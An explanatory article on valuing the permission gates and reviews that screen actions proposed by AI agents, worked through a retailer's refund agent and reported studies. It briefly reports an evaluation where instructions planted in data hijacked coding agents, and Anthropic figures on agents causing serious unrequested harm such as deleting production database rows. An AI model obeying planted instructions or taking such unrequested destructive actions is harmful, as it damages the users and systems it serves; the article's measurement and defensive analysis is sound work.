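The release rate can vary by action. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few with the highest scores, which are almost certainly fraud. This makes better use of the budget a company gives its fraud team for losses on such tests, which might be $10,000 a month.

The analysis then weights each released action by one divided by its probability of release. A payment released with a probability of 0.2, for example, counts as five payments. The system has to log this probability at the time of release, because the weights depend on it.

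The weighted data can also be used to test other thresholds. Manapat gives an example with four observed payments. One fraudulent and one legitimate payment scored below 50, and each has a weight of 1. The other two scored above 50, a fraudulent payment with a weight of 5 and a legitimate one with a weight of 4. With a threshold of 50, 5/9 of blocks are correct, or 56%. A threshold of 62 would let the higher-scoring legitimate payment through, so every block would be correct, and the catch rate would stay at 5/6. A company with many more payments could compare any number of thresholds without running new experiments.

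Very low release rates make the estimates unstable. If a company releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, a single fraud among those released counts as 10,000 frauds. When Stripe tracked its model over a moving 90-day window, the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

The outcomes also have to be discovered. Cardholders may take weeks to dispute a payment, so Manapat waits about 60 days before using the data. Some fraud is never discovered. If the company with 400 releases recognises only half of the harmful ones, and it found 60, then there were actually 120.

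Random release has the advantage of sending the action through the real payment system and any later audits, so it measures several parts of the avoided-loss formula together. To include re-attempts, the company should compare total later losses from customers whose requests it released with those from similar customers whose requests it blocked.

The company should make one random draw per customer and apply it to all of that customer's requests. If it made a new draw for each request, a swindler who made 50 requests at a 2% release rate would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

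### Rules that record without blocking

A company can test a stricter rule by logging the actions the rule would block while still letting them run, as AWS and Uber do in dry runs. The company then sees how each of those actions turned out. Suppose a proposed rule would have blocked 120 of the refunds the retailer allowed last month, and 12 of them proved harmful. At $150 saved for each harmful refund blocked and $10 lost for each harmless one, the rule would have been worth 12 × $150 − 108 × $10 = $720.

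This is a good test of a new rule added to an existing gate, because it adds no harm beyond what the company already accepts. Using it to test the existing gate would be expensive, because the retailer would have to stop enforcing its blocks, which are worth $14,020 a month.

A dry run blocks nothing, so estimates based on it assume that the agent and the customer would have behaved the same way after a block. But the agent might have found another route, or the customer might have tried again or gone elsewhere.

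### Replaying old proposals

A company can also run a new gate on proposals from an old log. This is quick and works because a program can rule on an old case as if it were new. D'Amour points out that human decisions can't be repeated this way. Once a loan officer has decided a case with a model's advice, nobody can observe what the same officer would have decided without it.

Replay can't give an exact value for a new gate that allows actions the old one blocked. Suppose the new gate would allow 60 of the retailer's 198 blocked refunds and otherwise rule in the same way. If all 60 were legitimate, the retailer would gain 60 × $10 = $600. If all were harmful, it would lose 60 × $150 = $9,000. The width of this range is:

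number of actions the old gate blocked and the new gate allows × (loss from a missed harm + cost of a false block) = 60 × $160 = $9,600

D'Amour explains this kind of result for comparing a new AI system with past human decisions. A longer log wouldn't narrow the range relative to the number of refunds, but releasing a few of those 60 at random would.

Replay also keeps the agent's later proposals fixed. For example, Chen's tests on recorded service agents show which recorded actions a budget would have covered, but not what the agents would have done after a refusal.

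### Actions too dangerous to release

Random release is unacceptable when the harm is severe and irreversible. If the 60 harmful actions in the earlier example had each cost $1 million, the experiment would have cost $60 million. Lowering the release rate reduces the expected loss, but a single release could still destroy a customer's data.

Sometimes the company can make the action reversible before allowing it. It could let the agent delete a table but keep a hidden copy for 30 days, or let it send a payment that the bank holds until the next morning. Otherwise, the company can run the action in a sandbox, a copy of the system with no connection to real customers or money.

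Researchers can run the same test in a sandbox with and without a gate. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in data that coding agents would read. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with an automated reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For the latest Claude models, the rates were 0.09% without permission checks and zero in auto mode, so there was almost nothing for the gate to prevent in this test.

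The gate could still be useful against other attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised these attacks against an earlier Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. Ten runs of the same scenario are also not independent tests. If a scenario gives the same result every time, zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Sandboxes are most useful for harm that happens inside the computer system. The retailer could delete a copy of its order database and measure how long it takes to restore, which would give a better estimate of severity. But a sandbox can't show whether a customer who wants a refund has returned the goods, because that fact is not in the system.

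A company can also fill in missing outcomes with expert judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose doing this for cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If experienced reviewers would nearly always refuse a certain kind of request, the company could label those requests as harmful in its training data. This assumes that the reviewers are right when they agree, an assumption that would be wrong if they shared a prejudice against new customers.

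Where none of this is possible, a range is better than a single figure. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) shows how to calculate such ranges from assumptions about hidden differences between allowed and blocked cases. For example, if 4% of similar allowed refunds are harmful and the retailer assumes that blocked ones are one to five times as risky, then between 4% and 20% of the blocked refunds would have been harmful. At the retailer's prices, the best ruling could be to allow, escalate or block, depending on where the true rate falls in that range, so the retailer would need better evidence to choose.

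### Strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers differ in how much they approve, and a company can learn from those differences if it assigns cases to them at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 refunds:

| | Approved | Harmful refunds among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 900 | 50 |
| Strict reviewer | 800 | 30 |

Each extra approval gains $10 if the refund is legitimate and loses $150 if it is harmful. The difference in value is therefore:

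$10 × difference in approvals − $160 × difference in harmful approvals

For the strict reviewer compared with the lenient one, this is $10 × (−100) − $160 × (−20) = $2,200. The retailer can observe all the outcomes used in this calculation, even though it doesn't know how many of the refused refunds were harmful. Because the retailer assigns cases at random, both reviewers receive the same number of harmful refunds on average, so the unknown total cancels out of the comparison. D'Amour shows that the same approach works for any two groups of human decisions in a randomised trial.

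Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used such a trial to study bail in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They randomly chose the cases in which a judge received an algorithm's recommendation, and the judge always made the final decision. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made them less accurate. The retailer could run a similar trial by showing reviewers the gate's estimated chance of harm in a random half of the cases.

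We can conclude from the table that 20% of the 100 extra approvals were harmful only if the strict reviewer would also refuse everything the lenient one refuses. If each would approve some refunds that the other refuses, the 100 is the difference in size between two groups of refunds, and the 20% doesn't measure the share of harmful approvals in either group.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method uses differences between decision-makers to test a model. The retailer would start with the lenient reviewer's 900 approvals, whose outcomes it knows. The model would then refuse the 100 it rates riskiest, leaving 800, the same number the strict reviewer approved. If 25 harmful refunds remained, the model would have done better than the strict reviewer, who approved 30 harmful ones. Having five fewer harmful refunds would be worth $800 at the retailer's prices.

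Contraction fails if the lenient reviewer received easier cases, and it can't evaluate a model that would approve refunds that reviewer refused. Random assignment of cases matters because unrecorded features of a case can affect both the decision and the outcome, a problem described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). If the retailer sends its most suspicious cases to its strictest reviewer, that reviewer may approve more harmful refunds than other reviewers despite judging cases better.

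### When one ruling affects the next action

Most of these methods assume that the ruling on one action doesn't affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. It happens all the time with agents, because a blocked agent often tries something else.

Suppose 100 swindlers each want one $150 refund and will try up to three times. A working gate would block every attempt. To measure its value, the retailer runs an experiment in which it enforces each block with a probability of one half:

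| | Result |
|---|---|
| Swindlers who eventually get paid | 100 × (1 − 0.5³) = 87.5 |
| Blocks enforced | 100 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 87.5 |
| Avoided loss if each block counts as $150 | $13,125 |
| Actual avoided loss during the experiment | 12.5 × $150 = $1,875 |

The full gate would save $15,000 by blocking every attempt, but neither dollar figure gives this value. The experiment failed because it changed the treatment partway through each swindler's attempts.

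The solution is to randomise by session, so the retailer should enforce either all the blocks in a customer's session or none of them, then compare the total loss per session. Manapat gives the same advice for payments, because a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. For an agent, the session should cover everything it does after a block, including any legitimate work it finishes another way or abandons.

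Even whole sessions can affect one another. Swindlers may share a method that works, agents may edit the same files, and extra escalations in one session delay reviews in others. The company should then randomise whole teams or stores instead of sessions.

Larger groups provide less information for the same number of sessions, because sessions in the same team tend to resemble each other. If each team has m sessions and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions in the same team, the number of sessions is worth:

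number of sessions ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 100 teams of 200 sessions each and a correlation of just 0.02 between sessions in the same team, the company's 20,000 sessions provide only as much information as about 4,000 independent ones.

### Staggered rollout

A company that plans to give every team a gate can still run an experiment by introducing it at different times. It puts the teams in a random order and compares those that have the gate with those still waiting. Suppose one group of stores gets the gate in March and another in May:

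| Monthly losses | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gate from March | $30,000 | $14,000 |
| Gate from May | $30,000 | $26,000 |

Losses in the March group fell by $16,000, but losses in stores without the gate also fell by $4,000, perhaps because fewer people request refunds in spring. The gate therefore reduced losses by an estimated $12,000. This estimate assumes that, without the gate, losses in both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is more plausible if many stores get the gate in random order than if managers start with the stores that have the most fraud.

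The estimate is also wrong if swindlers move from one group to the other. Suppose $3,000 of the May group's April losses came from swindlers whom the gate had driven out of the March stores. Without any gate, each group would have lost $23,000, for a total of $46,000. The two groups actually lost $40,000, so the gate saved $6,000, half of the estimate. The comparison counted the moved losses twice, as a saving in the March group and as part of the baseline in the May group.

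A staggered rollout captures re-attempts and lost work within each store, which a dry run misses. It measures rare, severe losses poorly, because two months without a disaster in either group would be no evidence of a difference between them.

### Comparing manual approval with auto mode

Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manual-approval Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode, but it did not assign the modes at random.

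A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a production database. The gap between the modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

If the gate caused the whole difference, it reduced serious harm by 62%. But the way Anthropic selected the sessions could produce the same gap without any effect. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and the same number with serious harm:

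| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, which makes the percentage lower. That could happen if the classifier's blocks helped trigger a flag, or if auto mode sessions were longer and gave the systems more to react to. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If the systems instead flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the true benefit would be larger than the percentages suggest.

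Users may also choose different modes for different work. Suppose 10% of flagged sessions on live production systems contain serious harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode the user chooses. If production work made up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. This concern is realistic because Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

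Users who switch to auto mode may also be more experienced than those who don't, and may write clearer instructions. Everyone in the sample had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so the results may not apply to companies that refuse.

Errors by the grading model could also affect the gap. If it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both modes and caught all real cases, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, which would make auto mode look even better. But the grading model might share the classifier's tendency to wrongly conclude that the user agreed to an action, and so leave out some harmful actions as requested. If it missed half of the serious harm in auto mode for this reason, the true rate there would be 4.8%. Anthropic doesn't report that people checked these grades.

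The uncertainty in the difference also depends on the number of sessions, which Anthropic doesn't give. The 95% interval would be about 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points with 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, but it would include zero with 100 in each.

Auto mode may still be safer despite these problems. The gap is consistent across severity levels, so it is less likely to be an accident of grading at one threshold, and the result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers. But the size and direction of the effect are both uncertain, so a company shouldn't use the 62% to calculate an avoided loss. A much better study would randomly assign the modes to teams, grade a random sample of all their sessions, and have people check some of the grades without knowing which mode was used.

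### What no experiment can show about a single case

Even a perfect experiment measures only averages. If 15% of randomly released actions cause a loss of $150 and the rest cause none, the expected loss from a blocked action of the same kind is $22.50. The company still can't tell from the experiment whether a particular blocked action would have caused a loss. It may sometimes find out by investigating, for example by finding the returned goods in the warehouse.

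This limit also affects some questions about groups. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients the treatment saves | 30% | 40% |
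| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A trial that recorded only survival would show 80% survival with either treatment and 50% without treatment. It couldn't reveal that Treatment 2 kills some people who would otherwise have lived, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, counting cases in which the person would have been worse off as zero:

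harm = average of max(0, value under the default − value under the action)

Expected benefit is calculated the same way, in reverse. The average effect of an action is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, and it is 30 percentage points for both treatments. To avoid harming people, a decision-maker can give harm extra weight. If each percentage point of harm subtracts one extra point from a treatment's score, Treatment 2 scores 70 and Treatment 1 scores 80. Weighting harm this way requires a causal model of who would have lived, which the survival rates alone can't provide.

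A gate raises the same problem. Suppose a randomised test finds that 30% of customers leave the retailer after a block and 20% leave after their refund runs. Blocks therefore increase departures by 10 percentage points, but the share of customers who leave because of a block could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. At the upper end, 30% leave because of the block and another 20% stay because of it, perhaps because they spend longer talking to a helpful member of staff. If every customer is worth the same, the retailer's profits depend only on the average effect. A plan to compensate the customers it drove away, however, would depend on the unknown share who left because of the block.

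People also disagree about what harm means. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts the counterfactual account with a causal one, under which a decision harms someone only if it is a cause of the harm. Suppose a gate allows a fraudulent refund, but the swindler would have got the same money from a member of staff if the gate had blocked it. Under the counterfactual account, the gate did no harm because the retailer would have lost the money anyway, but under the causal account it may still have done harm. The counterfactual account is right for calculating avoided loss, while the causal one may be more useful for deciding who is responsible.

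### Which losses data can identify

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which of these comparisons are possible. They consider losses that depend on what would have happened under every available decision, not only the one made. They prove that data can identify the difference in average loss between any two policies only if the loss is additive:

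loss = a part that doesn't depend on the decision + a separate part for the outcome under each possible decision

Each separate part may depend on the decision made, but not on two outcomes together. For example, data can show how often refunds are harmful when allowed and how often they are harmful after review, but not how often the same refund would be harmful under one decision and harmless under the other.

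The result assumes that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each decision, and that no hidden factor influences which decision it receives. A gate that always blocks large refunds violates the first assumption, but releasing some of them at random can satisfy it.

In their main example, a judge can release a defendant, release them under supervision or keep them in jail, which are much like a gate's three decisions. The judge might regret jailing someone who would have committed no crime if released. This regret is additive because it depends only on the decision and the outcome under release. The cost of a false block has the same form because it depends on whether the gate blocks a refund that would have been harmless if allowed. The retailer can therefore estimate it from refunds released at random.

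By contrast, some penalties depend on two outcomes for the same person, such as an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime they would not have committed under supervision. Suppose the retailer adds a $20 penalty for paying a swindler whom a reviewer would have stopped. Of its 462 escalated refunds, 70 would be harmful if allowed and 14 are harmful after review. If review only ever prevents harm, the penalty applies to 70 − 14 = 56 refunds. But if all 14 were harmless requests that a reviewer turned into losses, for example by sending the money to the wrong account, then review would have stopped all 70 swindlers. The total penalty for allowing all 462 refunds could therefore be from $1,120 to $1,400.

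Koch and Imai show that this uncertainty disappears if the outcome can only be good or bad and a stricter decision never makes it worse. The second assumption is reasonable for most refund reviews, but the same experiment can't confirm it for each refund, so the retailer would have to defend it from knowledge of how its reviewers work.

When there are only two possible decisions, adding identifiable regret never requires a new kind of calculation, because a loss based on actual outcomes can always rank the policies in the same way. With three decisions, such a loss may not exist. Suppose the retailer especially regrets blocking an honest customer whom a reviewer would have approved. It can estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of blocked refunds to reviewers and following up the ones they approve. But no loss based only on the actual outcome of each refund can fully represent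 that regret, so the retailer has to add it as a separate loss when comparing blocking with escalating.

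## Adding the three accounts together

The retailer can add up its accounts for allowed, blocked and escalated refunds as long as all three use the same baseline. The totals below do not include the cost of running the gate.

| Baseline | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $0 | $14,020 | $6,090 | $20,110 |
| No agent | $32,740 | −$588 | −$2,842 | $29,310 |
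| A gate that blocks everything | $88,600 | $0 | −$490 | $88,110 |

In the last row, each legitimate refund that runs is worth $10, because it earns $4 and avoids a $6 false block. The allowed refunds are therefore worth 9,310 × $10 − 30 × $150 = $88,600. The blocked refunds add nothing because both gates block them.

Adding the best figure from each column mixes two baselines. The $32,740 for allowed refunds and the $20,110 for blocks and reviews add up to $52,850, but that total includes $23,540 of avoided losses that the retailer could never have suffered without the agent.

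### The question each baseline answers

By the no-gate total, the gate is worth having only if it costs the retailer less than $20,110 a month. At a running cost of $5,000 a month, it would leave the retailer $15,110 a month better off.

The agent and gate together are worth $24,310 a month more than leaving refunds to staff, based on the no-agent total and after subtracting the same running cost.

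The block-everything total is useful for planning an emergency stop. If the retailer froze the agent after an incident and refused every refund until staff could redo the legitimate ones, it would lose about $2,900 a day compared with normal operation. Sending requests straight to staff instead would reduce that loss to about $980 a day, which is a good reason to set up the handover before an incident.

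None of these totals can show whether to change a particular rule, because a change should be compared with the present gate. A gate worth $20,110 may still contain rules that lose money, and the retailer could gain another $1,290 a month if it could identify and block the 62 riskiest escalated refunds.

### Break-even analysis

The total of $20,110 depends heavily on the $150 severity, which a real company might not know. Break-even analysis leaves the severity open and works out how high it has to be for the gate to pay for itself. The gate blocks 100 harmful refunds and its reviewers refuse another 56, so:

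value of the gate = 156 × severity − 98 × $10 − 462 × $5 = 156 × severity − $3,290

The gate breaks even when a harmful refund costs about $21. If the gate also costs $5,000 a month to run, the break-even cost per harmful refund rises to $8,290 ÷ 156, or about $53.

A break-even figure is easier to defend than an estimate because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the severity. Suppose the finance team puts the cost of a harmful refund at $150, the fraud team at $400 and a sceptical manager at $70. These estimates differ almost sixfold, but all three are above the break-even figure of $53, so the gate is worth having. If the manager said $30, the retailer would need to investigate further, but only to find out whether the true cost is above or below $53.

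The same method works for other unknowns. If the severity is $150 but the retailer doubts that all 156 harmful refunds the gate stopped would have caused a loss, the gate covers its cost as long as at least 56 of them would have. A gate that costs $60,000 a year and exists only to prevent a $1 million incident breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that incident by six percentage points.

Governments use break-even analysis to judge regulations whose benefits are hard to price. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents it as a way for analysts to help with decisions that ultimately rest on the value judgements of a president and his appointees. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends the method in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, which calls it threshold analysis and treats the result as one of several aids to a decision. The office revised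 the circular in 2023 but reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025).

Sunstein (2024) describes a US rule on rear visibility in cars that shows why such a method is needed. The responsible department justified the rule partly by benefits it could not quantify. Many of the people at risk were very young children, so the standard value of $9 million for a life might have been too low, and it left out the lifelong anguish of parents who had run over their own child. The rule would also make parking easier. Listing such benefits doesn't show whether they cover the remaining cost, but with a break-even figure, officials would at least know how much the benefits had to be worth in total to do so.

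A gate with a lower break-even point isn't necessarily worth more. A smaller gate that stopped 50 harmful refunds a month at a total cost of $1,000 would break even if each harmful refund cost $20, compared with $53 for the retailer's present gate. But if each harmful refund costs $150, the smaller gate is worth $6,500 a month and the present one $15,110.

A gate can also pass its overall break-even point while part of it loses money. Before running costs, the retailer's blocks break even at a severity of about $10 and its reviews at about $41. If a harmful refund cost $30, the gate would be worth $1,390 overall, but the retailer would lose $630 a month on reviews.

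### Sharing credit among several controls

Suppose the retailer has two gates, and each would stop 80 of 100 harmful refunds if it worked alone. Together they stop 90, because 70 of the refunds are ones that either gate would catch. (If their misses were independent, they would stop 96.) There are several ways to divide the credit:

| Method | Gate A | Gate B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | 80 | 80 | 160 |
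| A log in which gate A runs first | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Loss from removing only that gate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal division | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The separate reports' counts of harmful refunds stopped add up to more than the number of harmful refunds there were. Using a log avoids this, but gives most of the credit to whichever gate runs first. Dividing the credit equally, which is also the Shapley value here, gives the right total and doesn't depend on the order of the gates.

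Deciding which gates to keep requires knowing what the retailer would lose by removing each one, as well as the right total. Suppose each gate costs $2,000 a month. Equal division credits each with 45 × $150 = $6,750, so both appear worth keeping. But removing one gate loses only 10 × $150 = $1,500, so the retailer should drop one and save $500. It should then recalculate, because the remaining gate now stops 80 harmful refunds by itself and is worth $12,000. A manager who used the $1,500 figure for both gates at once would remove both, losing $13,500 to save $4,000.

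The same thing would happen with the paid testers and the classifier in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. If each were counted separately, the total would be 1,080 stopped commands, more than the 1,053 in the study, although the two together would have stopped only 943. The testers stopped 143 commands, but only six of those were commands the classifier would have missed, so crediting human review with all 143 would overstate what it added by a factor of about 24.

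### How a measure changes behaviour

If a company rewards a team for a number, the team has a reason to raise it whether or not the company benefits. Suppose the retailer judges its gate team by the number of blocks multiplied by $150. The team then tightens a rule to block 300 refunds that the gate now allows, about one of which is harmful. The reported saving rises by $45,000, but the retailer is $2,840 worse off because it has refused 299 honest customers.

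Counting only correct blocks doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose engineers improve the agent so that it proposes 100 harmful refunds a month instead of 200, with the number halved in each of the three accounts. The value of the whole operation compared with no agent rises from $29,310 to $32,785. But the gate now has fewer harmful refunds to stop, so its value compared with no gate falls from $20,110 to $8,585. A team paid according to the gate's value would earn less because of the improvement. It would be better to reward the gate team and the engineers together for the operation's value compared with no agent. Tallam similarly proposes evaluating gates on safety and usefulness as joint objectives.

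Some users also respond to a gate by weakening or bypassing it. Permission checks are switched off at the start of 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions, and Anthropic reports that many users keep the checks but weaken them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can in practice do almost anything. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

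The 25% figure is good evidence that a company can't assume every action goes through its gate. But it doesn't show why people switched the checks off. Some may have been working in a sandbox, where bypassing the checks does little harm. Anthropic also uses the figure to argue for its own alternative.

If a quarter of the retailer's refunds bypassed the gate, and those refunds were no riskier than the rest, the gate would be worth about $15,080 a month instead of $20,110. The gate's log contains only the refunds it checked, so the retailer would have to compare the log with its payment records to find the others.

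Bypassing also limits how strict a gate should be. Suppose a stricter version is worth 20% more for each refund it checks. If it drives more than a sixth of refunds away from the gate, the retailer loses more than it gains.

### Losses that fall on other people

The accounts so far include only the retailer's gains and losses. A false block costs the retailer $10, but the customer also has to wait for money and argue for it. If these customers' losses counted as much as the retailer's, the blocked account would stay positive unless each false block cost the customer more than about $143 ($14,020 ÷ 98). A positive total still wouldn't compensate the 98 customers.

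An account based only on the retailer's cash can record harm to a customer as a gain. In the example, staff eventually pay every legitimate refund that the gate blocks. But if ten honest customers each gave up on a $200 refund, the retailer would keep $2,000 that it owed them, and its cash account would improve by that amount. The retailer should record such refunds as debts.

Leaving out other people's losses also leads to wrong rulings. Suppose the agent wants to send an email that has a 1% chance of exposing a customer's personal details, which would cost the retailer $50 and the customer $1,000. If the retailer's other prices stay the same and the gate counts only the retailer's loss, escalation is better than allowing only when the chance of harm is above 12.5%, so the gate allows the email. When the full $1,050 loss is counted, that threshold falls to 0.6%, so a person should check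 the email first.

It isn't always obvious who bears a loss. The retailer might recover its fraud losses by raising prices, in which case honest customers pay for them. As Febrizio and colleagues explain, the withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4 noted that when money is transferred, the people who end up better or worse off may not be the ones who first receive or pay it. A company should therefore report outsiders' losses by group as well as in total, because a gain to the retailer may cancel out a loss to its customers in the total even though the customers are still worse off.

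### Duties and Singapore's guidance for finance

A positive total doesn't excuse breaking the law. If customers have a legal right to a refund for faulty goods, a gate that wrongly refuses one may put the organisation in breach of a legal duty, as well as costing $10. The $14,020 from the other blocks can't make up for that breach. A value report should list breaches separately and never subtract them from a gain.

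The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published two relevant documents in 2026. The later one, its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management of 7 October, sets out what MAS expects of financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the guidelines cover AI agents. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from October 2027 and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle by October 2028. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

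The guidelines cover effects on outsiders as well as the company. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough only where poor performance by the AI is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the company, its customers or other stakeholders. Drafting emails is one such use. Decisions on credit and insurance need more attention because they may unfairly deny people a service. A bank also remains accountable for AI that another company built, so its own account has to include the supplier's mistakes.

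Under the guidelines, controls should be proportionate to the risk, which leaves room for the kind of calculation the retailer makes. But the guidelines also set limits that apply even when the gain is large. If a bank can't bring the risk of a supplier's AI within its risk appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, made a similar point about agents in a speech two days later. He said institutions must be able to ensure that agents stay within users' instructions, company policies and risk limits while complying with regulation (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*).

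Some reviews may therefore be necessary even if they lose money. In The Business Times, Pan argues that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be needed for audit or accountability, but that the bank should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. This test is sensible because without it, a team could defend any wasteful review as a matter of accountability.

### A record of one decision

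The earlier MAS document, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), is more useful for designing records. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS and industry partners published it in July 2026 as a proposed framework for agents that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

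Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that SAFR first checks the agent's identity against a register. It then retrieves the rules that apply and decides whether to deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it. A single structured record contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for the decision. SAFR adds every decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

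Such a record is enough to reconstruct a decision, but to value it the retailer also needs probabilities, prices, a baseline and the eventual outcome. This invented record covers one $200 refund.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund $200 for a coffee machine |
| Reason and evidence | Customer says it arrived broken and sent a photograph; the account is six days old |
| Agent and authority | Refund agent, version 12; may propose refunds up to $2,000 |
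| Rule and ruling | New account and refund above $100: escalate |
| Chance of harm | 10%, with a range of 6% to 15% |
| Severity | $150 after recovery |
| Expected value | Allow −$11.40; escalate −$4.40; block −$5.40 |
| Value of the ruling against no gate | $7.00, with a range of $2.20 to $13.00 |
| Effect on others | An honest customer waits for the money |
| Legal duty | Refund owed if the machine was faulty |
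| Related attempts | None in the past 30 days |
| Reviewer's decision | Approved after 22 minutes |
| Outcome, added after 60 days | No sign of fraud; the review cost $5 and changed nothing |

The ruling's value is a range because the chance of harm is a range. Escalating prevents an expected loss of $120 times that chance and costs $5. At a 15% chance of harm, escalating is still much better than allowing the refund, but $1 worse than blocking it. If the retailer records many such cases, it may need a more accurate estimate of harm for new accounts.

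The retailer should record both the ruling's expected value when the gate made it, $7.00, and the actual result, a $5 loss. Across many records, it can use the outcomes to check whether the estimated chances of harm were calibrated, but only if it investigates the refunds its reviewers refused as well as those they approved.

The outcome also has to be a new entry linked to the original. If staff could change the estimated chance of harm after a fraud came to light, the record would be useless for checking the gate. Some information will always be missing, but Tallam argues that a good record should still let investigators narrow down what the system could have done.

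### A one-page report

A monthly report should combine these records without hiding how uncertain they are. The retailer's ranges below assume that:

- a harmful refund costs $100 to $200
- 36% to 64% of blocked refunds are harmful, the range that a year of random releases might give
- up to a fifth of blocked harmful refunds succeed on a re-attempt
- reviewers catch 60% to 90% of harmful refunds
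- the gate allows 20 to 60 harmful refunds without review.

| Refund agent, monthly report | |
|---|---|
| Approved use and person accountable | Refunds up to $2,000; head of customer service |
| Coverage | Payment records show no refund that skipped the gate |
| Value of blocks, against no gate | $4,410 to $24,690 |
| Value of reviews, against no gate | $1,890 to $10,290 |
| Value of the gate after $5,000 running cost | $1,300 to $29,980 |
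| Value of agent and gate against no agent, after the same cost | $8,270 to $28,410 |
| Break-even severity | $42 to $87 |
| Rare, severe losses, not included above | $13,500 a year on average; $220,000 in the worst 5% of years |
| Effect on customers | 71 to 127 honest customers refused at first; about 392 kept waiting |
| Legal duties | No breach in a random sample of 50 refused refunds; the true rate could be up to 6% |

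The page also states what the agent may do, because an outsider can't learn the limits from a log of rulings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that banks need both a gate that enforces limits and a document that lets others inspect them. For a similar reason, the page lists effects on customers and legal duties beside the monetary figures. Under the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, agencies were supposed to summarize important effects they couldn't price and display that summary prominently in their analysis. The revision is no longer in force, but the advice is still good.

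The two totals shouldn't be added, and they can move in opposite directions. If harmful refunds cost more, the gate is worth more compared with no gate, but the agent is worth less compared with staff because some harmful refunds still get through. The low end for the gate therefore uses a severity of $100, while the low end for the whole operation uses $200.

Each range also puts all the bad assumptions at one end and all the good ones at the other, so the true value is more likely to be somewhere in the middle. Even under the worst assumptions for the gate, the break-even severity is $87, below the lowest estimate, $100. The retailer can therefore keep the gate without settling on a single value for it.

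The ranges also help the retailer decide what to measure next. If it could narrow the severity to between $140 and $160, the gate's value would be between about $5,250 and $22,380. Narrowing the harmful share of blocks to between 45% and 55% would help less, giving a range of about $2,920 to $26,200. The retailer should therefore start by tracing how much it recovers from past frauds, which it can do from its existing records without releasing any more blocked refunds.
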